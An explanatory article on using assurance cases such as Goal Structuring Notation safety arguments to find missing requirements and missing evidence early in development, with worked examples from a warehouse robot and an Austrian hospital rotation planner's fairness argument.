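# Assurance cases used during development to expose missing requirements and unavailable evidence

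## What an assurance case is and how writing one exposes gaps

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property can be security, reliability or fairness; when it is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The definition includes the setting because almost nothing is safe everywhere. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) gives the example of a house brick, which nobody can argue is safe without first specifying how people will use it.

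Safety cases came out of British industrial accidents. The nuclear industry adopted them after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 people, recommended them for the offshore industry. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the use of an explicit argument in safety cases to the late 1970s, when British engineers found that a narrative report was not a good way to account for a computer-based reactor shutdown system.

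Most standards list the evidence a developer has to produce but don't explain why that evidence is enough. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby observes that it contains no explicit rationale for its methods. A developer can check their evidence against such a list, but to find out whether the list itself is missing something, they have to argue from the main claim downwards.

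Finding gaps in a safety case is more useful early in development. Kelly describes a plant at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, whose designers at first worked more or less independently of the safety case. The safety department found significant hazards in their firm proposal. The designers produced another, again without considering the safety case, and it had other significant problems. Only the third redesign, which treated the safety case as a source of design requirements, produced a plant that could be argued to be safe. Kelly takes this example from a 1996 conference paper and admits that few practitioners publicise such failures. This one example shows that a late safety case can lead to repeated redesign, but not how often that happens.

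A British defence standard that Kelly cites calls for three versions of a software safety case: a preliminary one after the requirements review, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. The preliminary version contains hardly any evidence. The team uses it to set out the claims it intends to make and the kinds of evidence it expects to have, while the design is still easy to change.

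### The notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most common way to draw a safety argument, according to Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six kinds of element and a marker for unfinished work. Most of the examples below follow the standard's running example, a fictional factory press.

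| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Argue over every known operating hazard |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | An inspection report |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a goal or strategy | The press design; the list of hazards |
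| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The hazard list is complete |
| Justification | A reason for a goal or for the choice of a strategy | The industry standard permits this approach |
| Undeveloped marker, a hollow diamond | A sign that a goal or strategy still lacks support | The press halts if someone tampers with the safety cage |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it.

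A diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped, meaning it still needs support, so a reader can count the gaps by counting the diamonds. Assumptions have no diamond because the case will never support them. The notation therefore allows a team that runs out of evidence for a claim to redraw it as an assumption, which removes the gap from the count. Reviewers have to read the assumptions as closely as the undeveloped claims.

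Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the London firm Adelard developed, is the alternative notation to GSN and is common in the nuclear industry. Its claims, arguments and evidence correspond to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. Rushby considers the differences mainly ones of emphasis, but one of them can help expose gaps. A GSN author may connect a goal directly to its sub-goals without writing a strategy. CAE requires an argument between a claim and its sub-claims, and this includes a side-warrant, which states the conditions under which the sub-claims are enough. For example, safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings do not guarantee a safe aeroplane, and an engineer who tries to write the side-warrant for that step will notice that no sub-claim covers how the parts work together.

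Rushby finds a gap of this kind in a sample argument from the GSN standard, about a control system with three hazards. The argument shows that one hazard has been eliminated and that each of the other two is rare enough, but it contains no claim about two hazards occurring together.

### Kelly's six steps

Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN in his doctoral thesis at York, gave a procedure for building the argument from the top down. The steps below apply it to the press.

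1. State the claim as a sentence that can be true or false: the press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant. Hawkins stresses that the team does not thereby assume the claim. It sets out to learn whether the claim holds.
2. Fix what the claim is about, by attaching the press design, the operating procedure and a description of the plant as context.
3. Choose a strategy. The press has two: address every known operating hazard, and show compliance with every applicable standard.
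4. Fix what the strategy rests on. "Every known operating hazard" has no content until somebody attaches a list. Assumptions, and reasons for choosing this strategy, go in here too.
5. Carry the strategy out by writing the new claims. The hazard list has three entries (the plunger traps the operator's hands, the drive machinery traps the hands, the drive machinery traps the upper body), so there are three claims that the press design deals with them. Each goes back to step 1.
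6. When a claim is specific enough for a document or test result to support it directly, cite that evidence and stop.

Missing requirements turn up mostly at step 5. In the press example, the claim about hands in the drive machinery leads to two more specific claims: a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. An inspection report can settle whether the cage is there. But to halt, the press needs a way to detect that the cage is open and cut the drive. If the specification describes a cage but no sensor to detect that it is open, the team has found a missing requirement, possibly before anyone has built anything.

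Steps 2 and 4 can expose smaller omissions. For example, part of Kelly's preliminary argument for a new car braking system is that the new brakes are safer than existing ones. The team cannot plan that comparison until it decides which existing system to use as the baseline.

How much step 5 can catch depends on the strategy chosen at step 3. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim), points out that safety claims typically assert that the system meets all its safety requirements, and so depend on those requirements being complete. A team that writes one claim per requirement will never find an omission this way, because every claim comes from the specification it is supposed to check. An argument over hazards starts instead from what could hurt someone. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou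 and colleagues, shows an argument for a press controller that covers both the stated safety requirements, such as that releasing the controls early enough aborts the stroke, and software hazards, such as the press closing unintentionally. The hazard part of the argument could lead the team to a function nobody had specified.

Hazard logs also have omissions. In Hawkins's worked example, an insulin pump, the log has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. A report from earlier pumps then shows that some patients react allergically to the materials, and the team adds this hazard to the log. Because the argument has to cover every hazard in the log, the team now needs a fourth claim, and something in the design or the choice of materials to make it true.

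Programmers discover other omissions only once they start work. They may find a condition for which the system requirements define no behaviour, or a required behaviour that they cannot achieve. Rushby writes that in aviation, programmers report these problems to the systems engineers, who decide whether to add what the industry calls a derived requirement. A full software assurance case therefore needs a claim that this reporting works.

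At step 6, the author draws the circle for a solution and may find that no evidence is available to put in it. Early on this is normal and even useful. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, recommend using the goals to plan the detailed analyses before carrying them out, so that the contribution of each is clear. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automatic review of assurance cases, likewise describes the cases as a way for engineers to determine which analyses to perform. Weaver and colleagues give a small example about whether a software routine is of high quality. Black-box tests support one low-level claim and a requirements document supports another, but three claims are still undeveloped. Those three claims show the team what work is outstanding, but the team needs ordinary project planning to schedule it.

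The press, the pump and the software routine are teaching examples whose authors chose what was missing, so none of this is evidence that the method finds more gaps than other methods would.

### Five states of a lowest-level claim

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates the lowest level of an unfinished argument. The robot carries shelves through aisles where people also walk, and its rate of failing to stop for a person must be below 1 in 10,000 encounters. The team plans to stage encounters at the marked crossings and use the results to argue that the robot will meet this requirement in daily work.

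```
Goal G1: The robot fails to stop for a person in fewer than
         1 in 10,000 encounters
  Context C1: One warehouse, current floor plan, top speed 1.5 m/s
  Context C2: "Encounter" = a person is in the robot's path and
              the robot has to brake
  Strategy S1: Argue from staged trials, and from reasons why
               daily work will match them
    Assumption A1: The software stays as it was in the trials

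    Goal G2: Under trial conditions the failure rate is below
             1 in 10,000
        NO AFFORDABLE EVIDENCE: needs 30,000 trials, budget
        covers 5,000
    Goal G3: Every robot in the fleet brakes as well as the
             trial robot
        EVIDENCE IN HAND: Solution Sn1, brake test reports for
        all 12 robots
    Goal G4: People in the trials move as staff do on a normal shift
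        EVIDENCE PLANNED: two-week video survey in May
    Goal G5: The robot halts when dirt covers its camera
        FUNCTION ABSENT: nothing in the specification detects
        a dirty lens
    Goal G6: Staff cross the robot's route only at marked crossings
        EVIDENCE AGAINST: site log records 14 other crossings
        last month
```

The labels in capitals are not part of GSN. In the standard notation, G2, G4 and G5 would all carry the same hollow diamond, although their situations differ. G4 needs only time, while G2 also needs more money. In other projects, the evidence can't be obtained at all because no method exists for producing it. Testing G5 would waste effort because everyone already knows the robot would keep driving. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes adding a label for deferred evidence and an estimate of its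 cost, so that when the system changes the team can rank the affected claims by cost and by importance to safety.

G6 differs from all of these because the team has a reason to think the claim is false. The newest version of GSN has a dotted arrow for attaching such counter-evidence to the element it challenges. A team that looks only for support can easily leave the counter-evidence off the diagram, and will then record G6 as merely unfinished.

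Broadly, the team can respond in six ways:

- add a requirement (for G5, the robot must detect a dirty lens and halt);
- change the design (use a sensor that dirt does not blind);
- schedule a test or study (the video survey for G4);
- narrow the claim or its context (run the robot only in aisles where staff do keep to the crossings);
- delay the release until the evidence exists;
- stop the project.

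Hawkins gives a slightly different list of ways to answer a challenge to an argument. It includes changing the system, changing the argument, and rebutting the challenge. For example, a rebuttal might show that all 14 stray crossings happened while the robots were charging, in which case the log would not count against G6. Hawkins also allows for claims that only the operator can support later, such as a claim that supervisors enforce the crossings, and for monitoring that would reveal problems in service.

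The GSN standard is narrower on this point. When an author cannot complete an argument, it recommends looking for more evidence and, if that fails, weakening the claim. The author works out what the available evidence supports, rewrites the lowest claim to match, and then reviews every higher claim that depended on it. SCSC warns that several of these may need rewriting too. This is sound advice for keeping an argument accurate, but a team that followed only this passage would revise its claims without changing the robot.

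### Where the 30,000 trials come from

Suppose the robot has the same chance *p* of failing to stop in every encounter, and that one trial does not affect another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a single failure is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants enough clean trials that a robot with failure rate *p* would produce such a run at most 5% of the time. That is the meaning of 95% confidence here:

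(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Substituting that and dividing by −*p*, which reverses the inequality, leaves

*n* ≥ 3/*p*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 trials (29,956 without the approximation). At two minutes a trial, that is 1,000 hours on the warehouse floor. Conversely, *n* clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. With 5,000 clean trials, the team could therefore claim only that the rate is below 6 in 10,000, which is six times the limit it needs to show.

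Completing 5,000 trials without a failure would not be strong enough evidence, because a robot that fails 3 times in 10,000, three times the permitted rate, has about a 22% chance of doing so.

The 30,000 trials are a minimum, because the rule holds only if no trial fails. After one failure, the constant rises from 3 to about 4.7 and the team needs about 47,000 trials. Even a robot ten times better than the target has roughly a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A software change mid-campaign would also break assumption A1, and the count would restart from zero unless the team could show that the change did not affect stopping.

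### Two ways to revise the plan

The team could add a second way to stop, such as a laser scanner that cuts motor power without going through the camera or the main computer. The robot would then fail only when the camera system and the scanner both fail. The chance of this is the camera system's failure rate multiplied by the scanner's failure rate *in encounters where the camera system has already failed*.

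The arithmetic looks very favourable. With the scanner switched off, 3,000 clean trials put the camera system's failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To reduce that to 1 in 10,000, the scanner has to catch nine in ten of the people the camera misses, which about 30 clean trials would show by the 3/*p* rule. Two results at 95% confidence guarantee only about 90% confidence in both together, so a careful team would hold each to 97.5%. That raises the constant in the rule from 3 to 3.7 and the total to about 3,740 trials, which the budget still covers.

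The difficulty has moved into the new claims:

```
Goal G2: Camera and scanner together fail in fewer than
         1 in 10,000 encounters
  Strategy S2: Multiply the camera system's failure rate by the
               scanner's failure rate when the camera has failed
    Goal G7:  The camera system alone fails in fewer than
              1 in 1,000 encounters
    Goal G8:  When the camera misses a person, the scanner misses
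              that person less than 1 time in 10
    Goal G9:  The camera misses that the team provokes resemble
              those of daily work
    Goal G10: Failures of shared parts, such as the brakes, are
              rare enough to ignore
```

To test G8, the team needs encounters in which the camera has missed someone, and the 3,000 clean trials contain none. The team has to provoke misses with darkness, glare or a person crouching behind a pallet, and G9 is the claim that these staged misses are like the real ones. It is not obvious what evidence would settle G9 before the robots have been at work for some time. G10 is needed because detecting a person does not help if the brakes do not work. The brake reports in Sn1 do not support G10 because they show how well the brakes perform, not how often they fail. The scanner itself is a new requirement and needs its own hazard analysis,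 starting with what happens when it cuts power to a robot carrying a full shelf.

Alternatively, the team could keep the robot as it is and change where it works. Suppose the target of 1 in 10,000 was set because the warehouse expects 10,000 encounters a year and its managers will accept, on average, one failure to stop a year. At the rate of 6 in 10,000 that the budget can support, there could be six failures a year. To reduce that to one, encounters would have to fall to 10,000/6, or just under 1,700 a year, which the team might achieve by fencing off most of the aisles.

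This is the standard's advice about weaker claims, plus a fence. The team rewrites G2 as 6 in 10,000 and goes up to G1, which no longer follows. A different main claim has to replace it:

```
Goal G1: The robot fails to stop for a person less than once a
         year on average
  Context C1: The same warehouse, with fences around most aisles
  Strategy S1: Multiply the failure rate by the number of encounters
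    Goal G2:  The failure rate is below 6 in 10,000
    Goal G11: Fewer than 1,700 encounters happen in a year
    Goal G12: The encounters that remain are no harder for the
              robot than the trials
```

The claims that carried the trial results over to daily work (G3 to G6) move under the new G2, and the team still has to deal with the dirty lens. G11 is easy to check once the fences are up, because the robot can log each time it brakes for someone. G12 is harder, because the people who meet a robot inside a fenced aisle will often be there to pick up a fallen box or repair a rack, so they may be kneeling or half hidden. The team staged its trials with people walking upright over a crossing, so some of the 5,000 trials would have to include kneeling people instead.

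Whoever set the old main claim must also agree to the new one. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from the managers' own estimate of encounters per year, they can revise it. If it comes from a customer's contract or a regulator's rule, the fence does not satisfy it, however few people the robot meets. The team's remaining options are then the scanner, a larger test budget, a delay or cancellation.

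## A fairness argument for a hospital rotation planner

A team that wants to claim its software is fair usually has no target number like the warehouse robot team's, and first has to find out what the people affected mean by fair. An Austrian research project did this for a program that schedules doctors in training, and wrote the fairness argument while the company was still developing the program.

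After medical school, doctors in Austria must work for fixed minimum periods in several departments, often at more than one hospital. A future general practitioner does nine months of basic training and then 27 months of hospital rotations. These rotations are hard to plan, according to Lindorfer's thesis on computing such plans, *Planung der Ausbildung von Medizinerinnen und Medizinern in Österreich* (2024). Every assignment needs a staff post, which allows the doctor to work in the department, and a recognised training place, without which the month does not count towards the qualification. Both are scarce, and most hospitals still plan by hand. Austria had 9,919 doctors in training in 2025, according to a national survey, D-HEST's *Resultate der Ausbildungsevaluierung 2025* (2025).

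Lisa Holzgruber used to manage doctors' training for a Viennese hospital group. She found no suitable software, so she founded the start-up rotable with two partners in 2020, according to Innovation Origins' *About rotable technologies*. The company's program plans rotations for qualified doctors in training and for medical students on clinical placements (both are "trainees" below). In the pitch for its first funding round, planned for October 2020, rotable complained that young doctors find posts through word of mouth, personal connections and Google, and it promised transparency to both hospitals and doctors. But hospitals would pay a licence fee for each training post, while young doctors would get a free basic version.

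The program is simpler than the phrase "AI system" suggests. The Viennese firm leiwand.ai, which checks AI systems for bias, reviewed rotable's code and data. Its *AI Tech & Solutions* describes the algorithm as a closed mathematical formula, so it probably did not learn from past plans and could not copy old prejudices from them. Most of the fairness questions concerned other issues.

The argument came out of the fAIr by design project. According to *fAIr by design*, the project record of the Austrian research funder FFG, the project ran from April 2021 to March 2024, with eight partners, including rotable, and five planned use cases. *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Hauer, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the computer scientist who led the sessions, gives the fullest public account.

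### Seven meanings of fair

The project members interviewed medical students, doctors and hospital administrators, whose views they thought they might not represent well enough themselves. The interviews produced seven aspects of fairness:

| Aspect | What people wanted |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planners take trainees' preferences for hospitals and departments seriously, and trainees can give feedback on the plan |
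| Stability | Trainees can rely on staying at a hospital for a fixed minimum period |
| Low waiting times | All trainees have the chance to finish in roughly the same time |
| Long-term planning | Trainees learn early enough where they will go next |
| Non-discrimination | No trainee is worse off because of gender, language or personal relations with doctors and planners |
| Transparency | Trainees have an idea of how plans come about, who influences them and what checks their quality |
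| Control | Everyone concerned can see statistics on how well the plans meet these requirements, and can comment on them |

Computer scientists usually take fairness to mean only non-discrimination, but Hauer notes that the project used a broader meaning from the start. Under the narrow meaning, the team could have tested the formula for bias but would have had no reason to ask whether trainees could comment on a plan. Even for non-discrimination, a bias test is not enough here, because the interviewees worried about personal relations with planners, and a neutral formula does not remove that worry if a planner can overrule its result.

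The table omits patients, although Lindorfer counts them among the groups with an interest in rotation plans because frequent moves between departments disrupt their care. Whether this is a matter of fairness is debatable, and the team should discuss it. Hauer's method at least allows for that discussion, because the team can record the assumption that the interviews found every relevant aspect, and a reviewer can then challenge it.

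### The eight phases

There was no established procedure for writing an assurance case about anything other than safety. Hauer and the project's companies developed one while trying it out on rotable's software.

1. List everyone who can affect the product or whom it affects. For rotable, this step led to the interviews.
2. Assemble a team, including a facilitator. Hauer prefers one from outside the development team, who will not be tempted to steer the discussion away from known problems. The rotable team had seven members: two from the consultancy winnovation, who represented the people directly affected; two technology experts from the firm Rania Wazir e.U.; two business experts from rotable; and Hauer as facilitator.
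3. Set up a shared workspace that can hold a large diagram. The team used Miro, an online whiteboard.
4. Have one person or a small group write a first draft, since a large group would spend its time on details that will change anyway. Hauer recommends giving each concern its own sub-claim directly under the main claim. After two joint meetings to learn the method, the winnovation members wrote a draft with a sub-claim for each aspect of fairness.
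5. Enable members to work on the argument between meetings. They can colour their changes so that the group can later keep, alter or remove them. The rotable team also spent time agreeing on technical terms that people might otherwise have understood differently.
6. Meet regularly, ideally with two to four people. Hauer and the winnovation members met every three weeks to remove duplicates and merge branches with similar reasoning. The technology experts joined later, as the discussion turned to how to produce the evidence. Then rotable inspected the whole argument, and the group adjusted it in two more meetings.
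7. Check which of the required evidence exists, and mark what is missing.
8. Revise the argument when evidence arrives, when the software or its setting changes, or when somebody thinks of a better argument.

No trainee sat on the team. The method allows a team to interview groups that cannot take part, but Hauer mentions no later step in which trainees checked the claims written on their behalf. A trainee who asked for their preferences to be taken "seriously" might have had views on what percentage of wishes would have to be granted to meet that request.

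The team also waited until the argument was complete to check the evidence systematically. An author who follows Kelly's steps can find the first gap before writing most of the argument, which would suit a software company that releases new versions every few weeks.

### Half the evidence was missing

The finished argument had about 20 steps, 70 sub-claims and 80 required items of evidence. About 30 of the 80 items were unique, so each appeared two or three times on average.

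When the team went through the list of evidence, it could not yet supply half of the items because the software lacked the necessary functions. One missing function, Hauer writes, was a way for trainees to give feedback on their plans. About a quarter of the evidence, such as statistics for trainees, was not in the original plans for the system.

The quarter is the more interesting figure. Unfinished software is bound to lack many functions. If rotable already intended to build a feedback form, the developers learned from the argument which claims would have to wait for it. That helps in setting priorities, but they did not discover a new requirement. The statistics for trainees were a missing requirement, and without an outside prompt, rotable might have finished the product without them.

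Neither figure directly gives the number of missing functions, because one missing function can leave many items without support. If the feedback form appeared in five places, for example, building it would fill five gaps. Hauer also does not say whether the quarter is part of the half or additional to it. If it is part of the half, the team could already supply about 40 of the 80 items; if it is additional, only about 20. It is also unclear whether the fractions refer to all 80 items or to the 30 unique ones. The published figures establish only that a large part of the argument had no support yet, partly because it needed functions nobody had planned.

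The team coloured the items accordingly, so that the developers could see which claims already had support. Hauer recommends colouring the affected claims as well as the evidence. This serves roughly the same purpose as GSN's hollow diamond and has the same weakness. Hauer's published figure shows all missing evidence and functions in the same grey, whether a function was already scheduled or nobody had thought of it. Two shades would have been more useful for planning the remaining work.

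The company planned to revise the argument every three months as part of its normal development process, at least until it could supply all the evidence. New functions are one reason to revise it, and expansion abroad is another. Co-founder Yannick Dues told Innovation Origins that the company wanted to offer its software across Europe, but according to Lindorfer, only Austria requires a doctor to have both a staff post and a training place. A claim about waiting times in Austrian hospitals would need a new argument for a country that allocates training differently.

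### From an interview to a missing function

The full argument is confidential, and the published figure shows only its general structure. But for the aspect called control, Hauer does report what people asked for in the interviews and a function that was missing. The steps between these two in the diagram below are a reconstruction.

```
Main claim: The rotation planner is fair              [published]

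  Sub-claim: It is fair in terms of control: everyone
  concerned can see how well the plans meet the
  requirements                          [aspect published,

wording reconstructed]

    Strategy: Take each requirement that can be
    expressed as a number, and show that number to
    the people it concerns                        [reconstructed]

      Claim: Trainees can see how many months
      without training progress the plans contain,
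      and how evenly these fall                   [reconstructed]

        Evidence: Test of a statistics page
        for trainees                              [reconstructed]

          STATUS: nobody had planned statistics
          for trainees                                [published]
```

The reconstruction uses months without training progress because they are one of the main problems in Austrian rotation plans. In these months, a trainee has a staff post but no training place, and so works without getting closer to qualifying. Lindorfer cites a report by the Austrian Court of Audit, which found that 65% of those who began training as general practitioners in 2016 did not finish in the prescribed time. Almost 60% of these had switched to another field. The rest, roughly a quarter of everyone who started, had interruptions or had to wait.

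A team needs to choose a measure before it can show that plans treat trainees evenly. Suppose plan A gives each of four trainees two idle months, while plan B gives three of them none and the fourth eight. Both plans average two months. Lindorfer suggests building fairness into the calculation by either keeping the variance low or making the result for the worst-off person as good as possible. Plan A is better on both measures, because its variance is 0 rather than 12 and its worst-off trainee is idle for two months rather than eight. But a plan that gives everyone six idle months would have a variance of 0 too, so a team that chose variance would also need a claim about how long trainees are idle.

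The fairness claim would also need context that defines "roughly the same time." A trainee who works half the normal hours takes twice as long over every part of the training. If the phrase means calendar months, the plan is unfair to every part-time trainee, whatever the software does. If it means months adjusted for working hours, the plan may be fair. The two readings need different statistics, and a developer with only the interview notes would have to guess which one to program.

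The same calculation could support both low waiting times and control, though not equally well. Such reuse may be how 30 unique items came to fill 80 places. For low waiting times, rotable could do the calculation internally and file the result without showing it to trainees. Control requires a page where trainees can look up the numbers. Such a page may have been dropped from rotable's plans because its paying customers were hospitals, even though its pitch had promised transparency to both sides.

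Some of the seven aspects can also conflict. A trainee who stays at one hospital for stability may have to wait for a training place that another hospital could offer immediately. An argument with one branch per aspect can have evidence under every branch without addressing how the planner trades one aspect against another. Rushby found a similar gap in the GSN example, which had no claim about two hazards occurring together. It is not public whether rotable's argument included a claim about trade-offs between aspects.

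### How much of this was due to the argument

Stakeholders had requested both of the missing functions that Hauer names during the interviews. Trainees wanted to give feedback, but the software had no way for them to do so. All stakeholders wanted statistics, but nobody had planned any for trainees. A product manager could have found both gaps by listing the interview requests beside the planned functions in a spreadsheet.

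Showing that the argument itself exposed something would require an example of a missing function that nobody had asked for and that the team discovered only by breaking down a claim. There were probably some, since seven aspects led to 30 unique items of evidence, but no example has been published. The trial also had no comparison group, so nobody knows what a requirements workshop with the same interviews and number of meetings would have found.

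The people who ran the trial also reported on it. In the workshop paper *Using Assurance Cases to assure the fulfillment of non-functional requirements*, Hauer, Müller-Kress and colleagues (2023) call the argument a great help to the industry partner, especially in thinking about future changes, communication and possible regulation. Two of the four authors worked for winnovation, which coordinated the project, and none came from rotable. The company's plan to keep revising the argument suggests that it saw some value in it, but the report of that plan comes from the same paper.

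No published follow-up reports whether rotable built the feedback form or the statistics page, or whether the three-monthly revisions took place. Hauer's thesis, defended in December 2024, describes the argument as it stood when Hauer's part in the project ended. As of August 2026, FFG's record listed the project as completed but included no results for any use case.

In *Integrating Fairness in AI Development* (2024), Reisinger and Wazir, the project's data scientists, discuss wider use of the method, drawing on work with three development teams. They stress the value of a "challenger", a person with or without technical training who points out whatever is unclear and could lead to unfairness. They also recommend deciding at the start which tests are feasible, who could run them, what data and knowledge they need, and what the team will do if the result misses the threshold. Some companies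 struggled to learn enough about data quality and systematic evaluation. For them, evidence could be unavailable even when the software had every function it needed, because nobody on the staff knew how to produce it. All the partners were small companies, start-ups or cultural and non-profit organisations, and Reisinger and Wazir had no chance to try the method in a large company. The paper gives no outcome figures for rotable.

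### Acceptance tests written before the code

An earlier proposal would have put the missing functions where programmers see them every day, instead of in a grey box on a whiteboard, which is easy to ignore. *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Hauer, Adler and Zweig, 2021) suggested combining assurance cases with acceptance test-driven development, in which customers, developers and testers agree on concrete examples of what the software should do and turn them into tests before anyone writes the code.

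For fairness, lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of the groups that might suffer discrimination join the usual participants. They collect situations that someone could perceive as unfair. For each situation, they look for a measure that would detect it among the roughly 20 fairness measures that computer scientists have devised, and set a threshold beyond which they consider the decisions problematic. If no measure detects a situation, they document that. Finally, they write the tests and automate as many as they can.

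In a hypothetical test of this kind for rotable, a trainee opens next year's plan, writes a comment and receives a confirmation. The test fails at first because there is no comment function, and it fails on every run until somebody builds one. The assurance case, by contrast, records why the group believes that software which passes these tests is fair enough, and which assumptions that belief depends on.

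Hauer and colleagues illustrate the idea with software that screens job applications. One of their tests swaps the gender in real applications and checks whether the results change. They also point out that a test result can depend on the mix of applicants in the sample. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to a majority group, and that the software wrongly rejects 5% of them and 20% of the 100 minority applicants. That makes 45 + 20 = 65 wrong rejections, or 6.5% overall, so the software passes if the threshold is 10%. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, the rate is 12.5% and the software fails. They therefore suggest that a team might need two thresholds, one for the realistic mix of applicants and one for the balanced sample.

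The thresholds also have to be achievable together. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), a British paper unrelated to the Austrian project of the same name, describes the dispute. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

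Both statements can be true. Suppose that a share *p* of a group will reoffend, that the program flags a share *t* of these people, and that a share *v* of all its flags are correct. In a group of *N* people, the program then makes *tpN* correct flags and *tpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend, so the chance that such a person gets a wrong flag is

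*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that in each of two groups, the flag catches 60% of reoffenders (*t*), and 75% of the people it flags reoffend (*v*). If half of the first group reoffends, 20% of its harmless members are wrongly flagged. If a fifth of the second group reoffends, 5% of its harmless members are. A harmless person in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though *t* and *v* are the same in both groups.

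A set of tests that required *t*, *v* and the rate of wrong flags to be equal for these two groups could never pass unless the program made no wrong flags. More development would not produce the missing evidence. A team that works this out while choosing thresholds can decide which kind of equality matters most in its setting and include its reasons in the argument. Kaas and colleagues point out that the company behind COMPAS has never publicly explained why it chose some measures over others.

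One weakness of the proposal is the main claim in its job example, that the system is fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. An employer could support that claim by discriminating only against people who are unlikely to sue. The rotable team started from what trainees and hospital staff wanted, which is a better basis for a claim about fairness. Another weakness is that automated tests suit some of the seven aspects better than others. A program can check whether every trainee received a plan six months in advance, but somebody has to ask trainees whether they understand how plans come about.

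The job-application case is an illustration, and the paper calls for industrial trials to determine whether the process suits ethical testing. The rotable project tried the assurance-case half of that process. Its eight phases do not include writing tests before the code, so there is still no evidence on whether combining the two works better than using either alone.

### Fairness evidence at each stage of development

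The rotable team began with people's concerns and asked what evidence each one needed. Kaas and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of York, also divide the work by project stage. They object that developers tend to assess fairness once, between development and deployment, after making most of the decisions that could make a system unfair. Their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, supports an assurance case that covers a project from planning to use. It includes an open-source tool for building the case and a map of fairness questions to consider during the project.

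Kaas and colleagues' worked example is a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. In the design stage, a team plans the project, formulates the problem, and obtains and analyses data. Development and deployment follow. Suppose the team obtains hospital records in which most patients come from a single ethnic group. If it has to support a claim that the data are representative at that point, it can still ask for records from other hospitals. If it first looks into fairness after training the model, it will find the unequal error rates but may have no time to get new data, and will be tempted to adjust the outputs until the error rates match. They describe this as treating the symptoms of unfairness instead of the causes.

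Some evidence must also be created at a particular stage of development. A claim that patients helped to define the problem needs a record of meetings held while the problem was still open. If nobody held those meetings, the team can consult patients later, but it cannot produce evidence that they shaped a decision already made. This differs from the warehouse robot case, where the team could always run more trials later if it had the money. A schedule of claims by stage is useful mainly because it shows the team which evidence it needs while there is still time to create it.

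The paper also considers fairness to a wider range of people. Much fairness research considers only the person the system makes a prediction about, which for the blood pressure tool is the patient. But the tool could also be unfair to the clinicians who use it if it gives some of them far more follow-up work than others. The rotable project interviewed doctors and administrators, but six of its seven aspects are about what trainees want, and only one, control, covers everyone.

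*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025), a later paper from the institute, proposes a two-stage process for gathering this evidence. First, during requirements planning, a team from several disciplines works with the people affected to define the claims and the evidence each will need. From then on, software collects the evidence from documents that AI developers already write. These include data cards, which describe where a dataset came from and whom it represents, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose, limits and performance. The team can set up some checks as pass-or-fail tests that run during model development.

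Sabuncuoglu and colleagues get from a broad goal to something a data card can support by working down four levels: the stage of machine learning, the component, the assessment and the implications. They apply the method to language models in finance. One system they describe summarises news articles and turns their tone into a "sentiment factor" for each company, which feeds into a larger market analysis. In an invented example for the data stage, the component could be the collection of articles, the assessment could be a count of articles by region and company size, and the implication could be that small foreign firms get unreliable scores because few English-language papers write about them. If the data card has no figures on regions, the team can discover the missing evidence before it trains anything.

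The software can confirm that a document contains a figure on representation, but a person still has to judge whether the figure is good enough. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues want evidence that is measurable and reproducible, such as benchmark results or audit trails. Most of the gaps the rotable team found would not have shown up in a model card or a data card, because these describe models and datasets, not items such as a feedback form for trainees. People could have found these gaps in the method's first stage, when they discuss what people affected by the system are owed. The automated second stage looks only for evidence that people specified in the first.

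Neither of the institute's papers reports a trial in which a development team used the method on a real product and changed the product as a result. The blood pressure tool illustrates the framework. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues call their finance case illustrative and test the approach with heuristic walkthroughs, in which evaluators step through a scenario and note where the method helps or fails. The collection software is available for anyone to download. Because the researchers choose the scenario, a walkthrough can show that the steps fit together but not how often a team under deadline would leave the data card blank.

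## Control software for an artificial heart pump

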